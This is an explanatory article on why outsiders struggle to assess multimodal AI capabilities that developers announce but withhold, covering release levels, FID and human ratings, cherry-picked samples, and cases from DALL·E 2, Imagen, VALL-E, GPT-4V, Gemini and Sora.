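# Multimodal AI capabilities that are announced but not released, and why outsiders struggle to assess them

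## What it means to announce a multimodal capability without releasing it

On 27 October 2026, Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, a model that generates a scene in pictures and sound that the user can move through and change while it runs. Only a small number of trusted testers whom the company had chosen could use it, The Indian Express reported in *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. Everyone else had only the company's clips and description to judge it by until 18 November, when Google gave access to eligible subscribers to one of its paid plans, as Rivas and Kumar announced in *Genie 4 is now available* (2026).

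Since 2022, AI developers have repeatedly announced that a model can see, speak, or make images, video or whole environments, but have kept the public from using the ability for months or permanently. An unreleased capability is one that the developer has described or shown but the public cannot use. Researchers, journalists and regulators who want to know whether the claim is true, or whether the ability is dangerous, have to work from whatever the developer decided to publish. How much they can learn depends on exactly what the developer has withheld, which the word "released" does not reliably indicate.

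### Modalities, and ways of withholding them

A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, audio or video. A multimodal model handles more than one modality, as input, output or both. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which generate images from text descriptions, and Meta's ImageBind, which links text, sound and visual data with movement and temperature readings.

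Whether a model accepts or produces a kind of data matters as much as the kind of data. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compared four leading language models of early 2025. It listed Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3 as accepting only text and code, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as accepting images too. All four returned only text and code, so "GPT-4 handles images" was true only of reading them. The risks also differ, since a model that reads photographs might identify a stranger, while one that produces them might put that stranger in a scene that never took place. *Beyond Release* points out that each modality needs its own monitoring and safeguards, and that images lend themselves especially to sexual depictions of people who never consented.

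A developer can withhold a whole model, which leaves outsiders nothing to test, or release it with one modality switched off. GPT-4 was in the second position in 2023, when Seger and colleagues described it as multimodal but added that OpenAI had not made the function widely available. Outsiders could question GPT-4 in text, but its answers were weak evidence of what it could do in other modalities. Good written answers about medicine are some evidence that a model knows medicine, but very little evidence that it can read an X-ray, and none about whether it will identify a person from a photo of their face.

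Finally, the developer may open the modality only to some people. Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4, went to trusted testers in August 2025. In January 2026, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced that Google AI Ultra subscribers in the United States could use Genie 3 through an experimental service. Because of the location requirement, a researcher in Berlin still had only the evidence available before that announcement.

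Real cases mix these situations. Seger and colleagues record in a footnote that GPT-4's image input was off for most people while some of Microsoft's corporate customers already had it through Bing Chat. Google had shown users changing a Genie 3 world while it ran, but the first version of the subscribers' service lacked the feature, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), so an American subscriber in January had the model without one of the abilities that had made it news. Whether "the model" is out is often too coarse a question to have an answer, so it makes sense to ask whether a given person can use a given ability on a given date.

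### Levels of release

The usual vocabulary for degrees of openness comes from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the release methods of systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels.

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer, and sometimes nobody outside one team, can reach any part of the system.
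2. Gradual or staged: the developer opens the system in steps and studies possible harms in between. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months.
3. Hosted: the model runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a web page or an app. They can enter a request and look at the result, and not much else.
4. Cloud-based or API access: users' own programs send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), so a researcher can automate a test. Some developers also permit fine-tuning, which is further training on the user's own examples.
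5. Downloadable: users can copy the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: everything is available, including data and code, as with BLOOM, a language model that over a thousand researchers built together.

Solaiman places Google's image generator Imagen on the first level of the gradient, although Google had announced it. Announcing a system does not move it along the gradient. She also warns that the samples a developer publishes with an announcement may show only animals, or people in silhouette. Viewers cannot tell from those samples how the model draws a face, let alone whether it draws some groups of people worse than others.

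The more open a system is, the more outsiders can examine it and the less its developer can do about misuse. A company can close an account on a hosted service but cannot recall a downloaded file. Release plans can also fail, as when Stability AI meant to release Stable Diffusion in stages but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted version opened. Solaiman found many more new systems after 2021, and many more closed ones. Google and DeepMind appeared most often among the closed systems.

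A developer can gate access at any of these levels, choosing who may use a hosted model, call an API or download a model. If it hosts the model, it can also revoke access later. Trials for trusted testers usually offer gated access to a hosted model.

In their 2025 paper, Solaiman and colleagues also distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which covers whatever a particular person needs in order to use it. They group those needs under resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skills, eligibility) and utility (whether the system handles the user's language or the modality in question). Meta had released the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model, but running it on one's own machines took at least eight specialised processors, which together cost about $200,000, not including servers. OpenAI had kept the weights of GPT-4, but anyone with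 an account could query it. GPT-4 was therefore more accessible for quickly checking a claim, while the Llama model was more accessible for careful study, because whoever holds the weights can keep one version fixed and run it without limit.

Eligibility rules are often the main limit on access to multimodal features. Solaiman and colleagues list age, country and region among the conditions developers set, and a subscription fee also restricts access. A developer can describe a feature as "available" in a press release even though most of the people competent to test it cannot use it.

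### What an assessment can measure

Suppose that a tester does get in. "Is this image generator safe with real people's faces?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Questions about a multimodal model can concern its capabilities, its tendencies or its safeguards. Capability is what the model can do under favourable conditions, such as produce a picture that friends of a named person would recognise. Tendency is what the model does when nobody is pushing it, for example how often it returns the face of an actual senator when asked for "a senator giving a speech". Safeguards are the measures that limit what users can get from a model, such as filters, refusal training and identity checks. A question about safeguards would be how many deliberate attempts to obtain a forbidden picture succeed.

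A single good likeness shows that a system can produce one. Failures are much weaker evidence, since the tester may have worded the request badly. Measuring how often the system tends to produce good likenesses requires making many ordinary requests and counting all the results, good and bad. Testing safeguards requires red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system produce harmful or wrong output, and this must be done through the product as users will encounter it. Results for one category of content may not hold for another. For example, Solaiman cites a finding that Stable Diffusion's safety filter mainly stopped sexually explicit images and let violence and gore through.

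When a request returns no image, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model was unable to draw it, was trained to decline, or drew it and had it deleted by a separate filter. Solaiman and colleagues make the related point that an interface can hide filters and so distort users' impressions of how well the model performs. The distinction matters in practice because safeguards are easier to remove than capabilities. Seger and colleagues argue that once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can bypass its safeguards and fine-tune it to add abilities, so safe behaviour under restricted conditions may not last. A developer that relaxes a filter after launch makes the same kind of change on a smaller scale, which puts the earlier safeguard test out of date but leaves the earlier capability test valid.

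Announcements mostly describe what a model can do. The public will live with the model's tendencies and safeguards, but a reel of clips contains almost no information about either.

### What an outside tester needs

A tester needs five things to answer any of these questions independently. All five are part of black-box access, which is permission to send inputs and read outputs without seeing the model's internals or training data. Some research also needs the weights, and there are proposals to give testers deeper access, but most outsiders have never had even these five things.

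When Google DeepMind announced Genie 2 in December 2024, the programmer Willison (2024) noted on his weblog that the public could not try it. He compared it with Oasis, a rival system from Decart and Etched that imitated the game Minecraft and that anyone with the right browser could try. Oasis players who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground found themselves in a new world, because the model had not retained their location. Players who choose their own inputs would naturally look up or down and discover this flaw, which a marketing department would be unlikely to film.

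Outsiders cannot see every output of an unreleased model, only the samples its developer publishes. A video model that succeeds once in ten attempts will yield about five good clips from fifty attempts, which is enough for a web page. The chance of getting no good clips is about half of one per cent. A model that succeeds nine times in ten could fill the same page, and a viewer who sees only the page can hardly tell the two models apart. This is a selection effect, the error that arises when somebody picks the published samples because they are good. Publishing the prompts does not remove it. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives the prompts but not the number of attempts behind each clip.

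Written claims can have the same defect. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that Genie 2 kept a world consistent "for up to a minute". Engadget later reported, in *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*, that in practice Genie 2 often began to hallucinate much earlier. Both statements can be true, because "up to" describes the best run rather than the typical one a user gets.

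Testers need many trials to find rare faults. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts and sees no failure, the failure rate could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, be as high as roughly 3/*n*. (The exact bound is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 0.05.) After three hundred attempts without a failure, the rate could still be one per cent, which would mean ten thousand bad pictures a day from a service that makes a million. After twenty, which an invited journalist might plausibly make in an afternoon, it could be about fourteen per cent. Public access also makes the attempts more varied. Solaiman recounts that Meta released a public demonstration of its language model Galactica in 2022 and withdrew it within three days, after members of the public had pointed out risks such as disinformation.

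Testers need a known and stable version of the model, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Solaiman and colleagues note that models behind an interface or an API can change without notice. A second tester who gets a different result may have refuted the first, or may have tested a different version.

The public doesn't benefit from a finding that a tester isn't allowed to publish. Even when no contract forbids publication, a tester has a reason to soften criticism if the developer can revoke their access.

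The table gives the typical case for each kind of evidence. "Paper" includes the system card, which is the developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

| | Blog post | Paper | Demonstration video | Invited trial | Public product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice of inputs | No | No | No | Yes, within the trial's rules | Yes, within the product's rules |
| Sight of every output | No | Partly: scores may cover every run, printed samples do not | No | Own runs, minus whatever filters remove | Own runs, minus whatever filters remove |
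| Enough volume | No | For the developer only | No | Depends on the allowance | Often, up to rate limits and cost |
| Known and stable version | Seldom | Often named, but perhaps not the version released later | Seldom | Sometimes | Seldom, unless the developer offers fixed versions |
| Freedom to publish | Yes, about the developer's evidence | Yes, about the developer's evidence | Yes, about the developer's evidence | Depends on the agreement | Mostly, within the terms of use |

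A paper is better evidence than a video, even though readers can't try the system themselves. If the paper reports how many prompts were run and how the results were scored, the selection effect shrinks, though readers still have to trust those figures. An invited trial looks close to a public product in the table, but its value depends on the usage allowance and the terms of the agreement, and a developer may disclose neither. Even a public product gives testers limited information about versions and blocked outputs. An API partly addresses this if the developer lets users specify a fixed version, since a tester can then send the same thousand requests twice and compare the replies.

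## 2022 and 2023: papers, scores and demonstrations without a model to test

OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022. Google followed with two rivals, Imagen in May and Parti in June. In 2023, Microsoft and Meta each described a model that imitates a person's voice. Of the five, only DALL·E 2 had outside users in the months after its announcement, at first a few hundred. For each of the other four, the public had a research paper, a page of samples and scores that the developer had calculated.

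### DALL·E 2's invited users

In February 2022 OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL·E 2, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to open the system to trusted users first, and OpenAI did so. When Vox wrote about it, about 400 people had access. They were OpenAI employees and board members, and academics and artists the company had picked. None could use it commercially.

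OpenAI also published a document on the system's risks and limitations, similar to later system cards. It included images, reprinted by Vox, that showed gender and racial bias in response to requests for lawyers and a flight attendant. OpenAI's researchers had also tried filtering sexual images out of the training data, because such images disproportionately harm women, and found that the model then generated fewer images of women overall. Admissions like these are credible because a developer has little reason to invent faults in its own product. They establish that a fault exists, but two examples aren't enough to show how common it is.

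The first usage figures came on 18 May, when Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over three million images. Of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, less than 0.05 per cent were flagged as possible breaches of the content policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of those flags. Even if users had downloaded all three million, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags and about 450 confirmed breaches. But these users were hand-picked and knew that OpenAI could close their accounts, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what the general public would attempt. The count also leaves out any breaches that nobody flagged.

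Some invited users ran tests for people without access. In *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, one of them described spending dozens of hours mapping the system's strengths and weaknesses and offered to run readers' prompts, which let outsiders choose inputs indirectly. Early experiments found faults, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 still has a few problems with concepts* described trouble counting and combining the properties of objects. Outsiders could learn less about faces, because OpenAI asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included them while it worked on the model's biases. The pictures in circulation therefore under-represented the subject on which bias would be most visible. Jang believed that the request had limited harm, and it may have, but it also meant that people without access could judge the problem only from OpenAI's account.

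OpenAI opened a wider beta of DALL·E 2 in July 2022. The same month, it announced a change that made pictures of people more diverse when a prompt did not specify race or gender. The evidence in OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* was an internal evaluation, in which users were twelve times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI did not explain how the change worked. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, researchers noticed that the system seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to users' prompts without telling them. When they asked for a person holding a sign and did not specify the wording, some of the signs showed the added words. OpenAI had apparently changed the prompts rather than the model, and outsiders could detect this only by choosing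 their own prompts.

### FID and human raters

Google gave nobody outside the company access to Imagen or Parti, so readers depended on its scores. The most prominent was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a collection of real pictures with a collection of generated ones. A program feeds every picture into an older image-recognition network called Inception and records the network's internal response as a long list of numbers. For each collection it then works out the average of those lists (μ) and their covariance (Σ, a table of how the numbers vary together), and combines the results:

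FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

The subscript r marks the real pictures and g the generated ones, and Tr is the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal. The distance is zero if the two collections have the same average and covariance, so lower is better.

In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) had Imagen illustrate 30,000 captions drawn at random from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. Imagen's FID, where lower is better, was 7.27, compared with 10.39 for DALL·E 2 and 17.89 for the first DALL·E. A month later, in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) claimed the record for Parti with 7.23.

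FID does not measure whether each picture matches its caption. If Imagen's 30,000 pictures were shuffled, so that a request for a bus returned a giraffe, the score would stay the same. FID is also insensitive to rare faults, since a few dozen deformed faces among 30,000 pictures hardly change it. Saharia and colleagues acknowledged that FID does not fully match perceived quality. They also used CLIP, an automatic score that estimates how well a picture fits its caption, but CLIP is bad at counting and may not penalise a picture of two dogs when the caption asked for three.

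A score also applies to only one configuration of the model. Raising Imagen's guidance weight makes its pictures follow the text more closely but look somewhat less natural. The team obtained the FID of 7.27 with a weight of 1.35 in the first stage of the system; a weight of 1 turns guidance off. A developer can calculate its score at one setting and make its gallery at another.

Because of these limits, the Imagen team also used human raters. Raters saw a generated picture beside the real photograph for the same caption and chose the one that looked more real. They picked Imagen's about 39 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean they could not tell the difference. When the team removed captions that mentioned people, the figure rose to about 44 per cent. Raters also judged whether a caption described its picture accurately, with 100 points for "yes", 50 for "somewhat" and 0 for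 "no". Imagen's pictures averaged 91.4 and the real photographs 91.9. The test used 200 random captions, and the team discarded raters who got more than a fifth of the control questions wrong. The test was careful by the standards of the time, but outsiders could not repeat it.

Preference scores depend heavily on what a system is compared with. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page reported that evaluators preferred the new system to the first DALL·E 88.8 per cent of the time for photorealism and 71.7 per cent for matching the caption. The photorealism score is not comparable with Imagen's 39 per cent, because DALL·E 2 was judged against a weaker model from the year before, while Imagen was judged against photographs. When Google's raters compared the two systems directly, they strongly preferred Imagen. Google could make that comparison only because OpenAI's researchers had let it use DALL·E 2 samples,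 as the Imagen paper's acknowledgements mention.

Saharia and colleagues used random samples for their experiments, without picking the best, but the first gallery in their paper shows "select" pictures. These include a panda making dough, a corgi in a house of sushi and teddy bears swimming at the Olympics. No picture in the gallery shows a person. Solaiman's warning about samples that show only animals fits this gallery closely, since the team's own raters had found that Imagen was worse at people. The paper's text does report an overall bias towards lighter skin and a tendency to draw professions according to Western gender stereotypes, but it gives no rates and describes the assessment as small-scale and preliminary.

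Researchers can select prompts as well as pictures. Yu and colleagues labelled their gallery "selected" and discussed a process they called "Growing a Cherry Tree", in which a person builds up a prompt step by step while learning what the model handles well. The finished prompt may then produce an excellent picture on the first attempt, so even an accurate count of attempts on that prompt would leave out the earlier attempts that shaped it.

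Google said it withheld Imagen because the model could be used for harassment and misinformation, and because of harmful content in its training data. An audit of LAION-400M, one of the data sets used to train it, had found pornographic images, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The team wrote that it would look for a way to balance the value of outside auditing against the risks of open access. It released no code or public demo in the meantime, and Google also kept Parti closed.

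### Reusable prompts and a substitute model

Google did give outsiders its test prompts, which anyone could run on any model they had. DrawBench, released with Imagen, has 200 prompts in 11 categories that test things such as colours, numbers of objects, spatial relations and written text. PartiPrompts has over 1,600, each labelled with a subject category and a type of difficulty.

*Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (2023) used DrawBench to compare Stable Diffusion with a version that the research team had trained further. One of the researchers judged pairs of pictures, shown in random left-right order, without being told which model had made which. The modified version won 60 comparisons, almost twice as many as the original, and there were many ties. *Test-time Prompt Refinement for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) still used DrawBench, this time on DALL·E 3, with requests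 such as a storefront with "Diffusion" written on it.

The prompts stayed in use longer than the models they came with, but they did not make Imagen easier to check. When Google used DrawBench, raters looked at eight pictures from each of two models and said which set they preferred. This method gives no absolute score, so comparing a model with Imagen requires Imagen's pictures. An outsider could compare a new model with Stable Diffusion on all 200 DrawBench prompts and still not know whether it beat Imagen, the model Google wrote them for.

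Stable Diffusion became public in August 2022, and for the first time outsiders could download a strong image generator and run it as often as they liked. Within three months they had produced the kind of findings the Imagen team had left to future work. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) found that a broad range of ordinary prompts produced stereotypes, including prompts that mentioned only a trait, an occupation or an object. Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Find Stable Diffusion Amplifies Stereotypes*, reported on related work by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face.

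Stable Diffusion thus served as a substitute for the models that outsiders could not reach. It showed that a model could turn a sentence into a convincing photograph, so nobody could dismiss the general claim as a trick of selected samples, and regulators could start thinking about misuse without waiting for Google. But a withheld model might still succeed where Stable Diffusion failed, and outsiders could not assume that a rate measured on one would hold for the other.

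Outsiders could learn only a limited amount about Imagen by testing Stable Diffusion. Both were trained on images from LAION, which supplied about 400 million of Imagen's captioned images. That is some reason to expect similar biases, but about 460 million more of Imagen's training images came from Google's internal data, which no outsider could inspect. The systems also differed in the component that Google's own experiments identified as the most important, the text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion's first version used CLIP's text encoder, while Imagen used a much larger language model called T5-XXL. When Saharia and colleagues tried both kinds of encoder in Imagen, raters preferred T5-XXL in all 11 DrawBench categories. Enlarging the encoder also improved the results more than enlarging the part that generates the image.

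Tests of one model are an even poorer guide to the effects of another's safeguards. Stanford HAI, a research institute, summarised work that found persistent stereotypes in Stable Diffusion and, despite OpenAI's guardrails, substantial biases in DALL·E, "often in a less straightforward way". A tester who had studied only Stable Diffusion could have guessed that DALL·E would be biased, but not what form the bias would take after OpenAI had intervened.

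### Cloned voices

In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which could imitate a speaker after hearing about three seconds of their voice. They did not release it, citing the danger that people would use it to impersonate others or fool voice identification. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) claims that VALL-E significantly outperforms the best earlier system on LibriSpeech and VCTK, two collections of recorded speech, and links to samples on a demo page.

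People are more easily satisfied by a voice sample than by a picture. A viewer can count the dogs in a picture, but a listener who has never met the speaker can judge an imitation only by comparing it with the short recording beside it on the demo page. Visitors also could not submit their own recordings, which is the test that matters most for fraud. Whether someone could imitate a stranger's voice from a phone message depends on background noise, accent and recording quality, and each demo sample covers only one combination of these.

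Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 and also withheld the model and code because of possible misuse. It still put considerable work into the launch, judging by the acknowledgements in *Voicebox* (2023), which thank people for building the website, coordinating the launch and lending their voices to the demo. Meta's announcement compared the model with VALL-E. A speech-recognition program transcribing the synthetic speech got 1.9 per cent of the words wrong for Voicebox and 5.9 per cent for VALL-E. An automatic measure of similarity to the original speaker gave 0.681 for Voicebox and 0.580 for VALL-E.

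Meta used the figures for VALL-E that Microsoft had published. It was claiming to have beaten a model it could not run, and nobody outside Meta could run Meta's own model. The comparison was possible because both companies had used public recordings and automatic measures, but small differences in how each prepared its recordings could have affected the gap, and outsiders could not check. In June 2024, *VALL-E 2* (2024) claimed that its system was the first to match human speech on the same two collections, but that model was not public either.

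### GPT-4's image input

OpenAI announced on 14 March 2023 that its language model GPT-4 could accept images as well as text. In a livestream that day, its president, Greg Brockman, photographed a hand-drawn sketch of a joke website, and the model returned working code for the page. Subscribers could use GPT-4 immediately, but only with text.

OpenAI supported the claim with scores on existing public tests. GPT-4 answered 77.2 per cent of questions correctly on VQAv2, which consists mostly of questions about everyday photographs. It scored 78.5 per cent on ChartQA, which covers charts, and 78.2 per cent on AI2D, which covers school science diagrams. The best earlier results OpenAI listed for ChartQA and AI2D were 58.6 and 42.1 per cent. These scores were better evidence than the livestream because outsiders had written the questions and could look at them, though they still had to trust OpenAI's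 account of how GPT-4 answered.

One organisation did have the image feature from March. Be My Eyes, which builds tools for visually impaired people, tested an assistant that described photographs from the user's phone. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the trial began with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers and had grown to 16,000 by September, with an average of 25,000 descriptions requested a day. The testers' photographs were more varied than those in a demonstration. They reported basic errors, sometimes stated with great confidence, such as a dish that was not on the menu. OpenAI wrote that it had noticeably reduced such errors during the trial, but gave no rates. Many testers could not compare a description with the photograph. They would discover an invented dish when they tried to order it, but an error about something they never acted on could pass unnoticed.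 Be My Eyes let users call a human volunteer to check an answer, and warned them not to rely on the assistant for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the road.

The sharpest disagreement was over faces. Testers wanted to know what the people around them looked like, which sighted people can see without asking. In July 2023 Hill reported in *The New York Times* (*OpenAI Worries About What Its Chatbot Will Say About People's Faces*) that the assistant had stopped describing faces to some users, and that OpenAI was concerned because the model could recognise certain public figures. A tool that names strangers from a photograph would threaten their privacy and might break the law in some places. As a compromise, OpenAI worked on letting the assistant describe a face without identifying the person.

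OpenAI made image input widely available in late September 2023, six months after announcing it. The system card, published with the product on 25 September, disclosed that training had finished in 2022 and that over a thousand early testers had used the feature for three months. To test whether the model would identify people, OpenAI used public sets of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of its own employees to stand in for private individuals. The released model refused more than 98 per cent of the time, and its accuracy was zero. These results describe the safeguards, since OpenAI had "steered" the model to this accuracy. The card's appendix treats the underlying ability to recognise people as a separate measurement.

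The model also declined 97.2 per cent of requests for illicit advice and all requests for unfounded conclusions about a person, such as guessing someone's personality from a photo. OpenAI did not state how many requests it had tried, so readers cannot work out how high the true failure rate might be. OpenAI had also used examples from red teaming to train the model to refuse unfounded conclusions, and it did not explain how much the test requests differed from the training ones.

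The outside red teamers described faults but did not report how often they occurred. Medically trained testers found that the model sometimes read a scan correctly and sometimes got the same question wrong. It could confuse left and right, because a scan shows the patient as if facing the viewer, with the left side of the body on the right side of the image. OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical use. The model also merged separate phrases that were close together in scientific figures. When testers showed it several state flags and asked where to move, it favoured whichever flag came first. None of these faults would show up in a text-only conversation, and several depend on details, such as the order of the pictures, that a presenter would have no reason to vary in a demonstration.

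*GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes* noted that few people had been able to try the feature as the public rollout began. OpenAI added API access on 6 November 2023, which let outsiders automate their tests. Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision*, a hands-on evaluation, found the model strong at answering questions about pictures and reading text, but unable to mark accurately where an object was. It also found that the model refused to identify people, which independently confirmed that the safeguard existed. Roboflow sells computer-vision tools and has a commercial interest in finding things that a general model can't do, though anyone can easily check whether the model locates objects accurately.

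*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,129 questions about 346 images to test whether models base their answers on the image. Many of the images come in an original and an edited version. One shows a famous optical illusion in which two equal lines look different in length. The researchers edited the drawing to make the lines unequal, then asked the same question again. A model that recognises the illusion and repeats the textbook answer will be right about the original and wrong about the edited version. GPT-4 with vision answered about two thirds of individual questions correctly, but scored 31.42 per cent under a stricter rule that gave credit only when it got every version of a question right. All the other models tested scored below 16 per cent under that rule.

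For *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) collected 11,500 questions with images, such as charts, chemical structures and musical scores, from university exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. GPT-4 with vision answered about 56 per cent correctly. GPT-4 without the images scored about 34 per cent, so roughly three fifths of the vision model's score was possible without seeing anything, through knowledge of the subject, clues in the wording or lucky guesses among the options. The researchers also examined 150 of the vision model's mistakes and traced 35 per cent to misreading the image and most of the rest to missing knowledge or faulty reasoning.

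MMMU is much harder than a set of school diagrams, so the gap between 56 and OpenAI's 78 does not show that the company exaggerated. GPT-4 also scored well ahead of the other models on both academic tests, which supports the claim OpenAI made in March. The tests added information about how the model failed. It was impossible to tell from the scores in OpenAI's announcement whether the model examined each picture or guessed well from the question. Removing the picture or altering it slightly could reveal this, but outsiders had been unable to do either for half a year.

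### Google's Gemini demonstration

Google announced its Gemini family on 6 December 2023. It reported that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, scored 59.4 per cent on MMMU, which would have put it ahead of GPT-4. Researchers outside Google had written the questions, but Google ran the test itself, and the public could not use Ultra until February 2024.

Far more people watched the video *Hands-on with Gemini*, which lasts about six minutes and shows a person's hands at a table while the person talks with a synthetic voice. The person draws a duck, and the voice comments as the drawing takes shape. The person hides a ball under one of three cups and shuffles them, and the voice says where the ball is. When the person makes a fist, then lays the hand flat, then holds out two fingers, the voice says the game is rock, paper, scissors. Viewers could reasonably conclude that Gemini was watching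 live video, listening to speech and answering aloud without delay.

The model was doing none of those things. In *Google's Gemini Looks Remarkable, But It's Still Behind OpenAI*, Olson (2023) reported for Bloomberg that Google, when asked, said it had made the video "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". The spoken conversation was added afterwards. Google had itself published a blog post showing some of the real prompts, which differed substantially from those in the video. For the hand game, the model had received photographs of all three gestures together, with a typed question and the hint that it was a game. A model that answers correctly under those conditions can recognise three hand shapes and connect them. The video implied that it could also follow movement over time, decide unprompted what to mention, and do so at the speed of conversation.

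Google denied faking anything. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote that all the prompts and outputs in the video were real, though shortened, and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". Google also pointed out that the video's description had carried a disclaimer. The disclaimer covered the reduced delay and shortened replies, but not the still images or typed prompts.

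## Sora, 2024 to 2026: from selected clips to public app to withdrawal

On 15 February 2024, ten weeks after Google's Gemini video, OpenAI showed the first clips from Sora, a model that makes video from a written description. The public could not use it until 9 December 2024, when OpenAI opened it to paying ChatGPT subscribers in the United States and Canada. A second version, Sora 2, followed in September 2025 with its own app. OpenAI closed the app in April 2026 and the API that September. Sora is one of the few multimodal systems that have gone through every stage from announcement to withdrawal, and outsiders had a different kind of evidence about it at each stage.

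### The first clips

The February clips included two people walking through Tokyo in the snow and what looked like archive footage of the California gold rush. OpenAI wrote on the launch page that Sora had generated all of them "without modification". That rules out retouching, but OpenAI could still have picked a few good clips from many bad ones. Will Douglas Heaven wrote in MIT Technology Review that the clips were impressive, but that OpenAI must have cherry-picked them and they might not represent Sora's typical output.

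OpenAI tried to answer this suspicion when its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted Sora videos made from prompts people suggested on X (Fortune, 2024). This was better evidence than the launch page, because OpenAI had not written the prompts. But Altman still chose which suggestions to answer, and nobody outside the company knew how many videos Sora had made for each. A quick reply doesn't show that there were few attempts, since a company with enough computers can run hundreds at once.

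Some of the clips had visible faults. Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* described a woman whose necklace was missing in some shots and whose jacket grew longer, and clips in which people or furniture vanished or multiplied. Faults in a selected sample are more informative than successes, because if OpenAI chose its best clips and they still had such errors, Sora's ordinary output probably had at least as many.

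The accompanying technical report, OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), outlined the method. One network compresses a video into a smaller numerical form, which the system divides into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. To generate a video, a GPT language model first expands the user's short prompt into a detailed description. Sora then starts with patches of random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the description. Another network turns the result into pixels.

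OpenAI claimed that scaling up video models such as Sora was a promising route to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. As evidence, it described clips in which objects stayed consistent as the camera moved, people reappeared after leaving the frame, and a man's bites left marks in a burger. It also admitted that Sora got many basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering, and that food did not always change correctly when someone ate it. OpenAI's report described its evaluation as qualitative and left out details of the model. Google's Imagen paper had given scores and the results of human ratings, whereas OpenAI used words such as "sometimes" and "often, though not always", which fit a wide range of success rates.

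A simulator also has to respond correctly when conditions change. To test this, a researcher might ask for a glass falling from table height, then from a few centimetres, then onto a cushion, and check whether the results differ as they should. A single clip shows only one outcome, and it may look right because the model was trained on many similar videos.

Researchers studying Sora had to work from what OpenAI had published. *Sora* (2024), an early review, tried to reconstruct the system from OpenAI's reports and existing research, and said it would be updated once an API was available. Sora was not yet a product. Research lead Tim Brooks said OpenAI had shown it early to find out what was possible and what safety research it needed, according to *These 5 new Sora videos take GenAI to the next level* in Tom's Guide. Safety researchers could respond to the general prospect of realistic generated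 video, but most could not measure Sora's own faults.

### What one good clip can prove

Suppose that a model produces a good clip with probability *p* each time it runs, and that its developer runs it *n* times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one good clip is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 300 attempts |
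|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

A model with a success rate of 1 per cent has about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one clip worth publishing in 300 attempts. It is therefore almost as likely to produce one as a model with a success rate of 50 per cent.

A viewer who starts out thinking these two success rates equally likely should become about 98 per cent confident in the higher rate after seeing one randomly chosen attempt that is good, because a good result is fifty times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. If the developer instead picked the clip from 300 attempts, the viewer's confidence should rise only from 50 to 51 per cent, even if the clip is identical.

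A larger gallery is somewhat stronger evidence. Fifty good clips require about 100 attempts at a success rate of 50 per cent, and about 5,000 at 1 per cent. But a company that trains such models may be able to afford 5,000 attempts. Viewers could estimate the success rate by dividing the number of good clips by the number of attempts, but OpenAI had not published the number of attempts.

Long clips may need heavier selection than short ones. Suppose a visible fault has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in each second of video, whatever happened before. About 60 per cent of ten-second clips would be free of faults, but only 5 per cent of one-minute clips. A claim that a model can produce a flawless minute of video could therefore be true even if the model rarely does so.

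### Measuring the published clips

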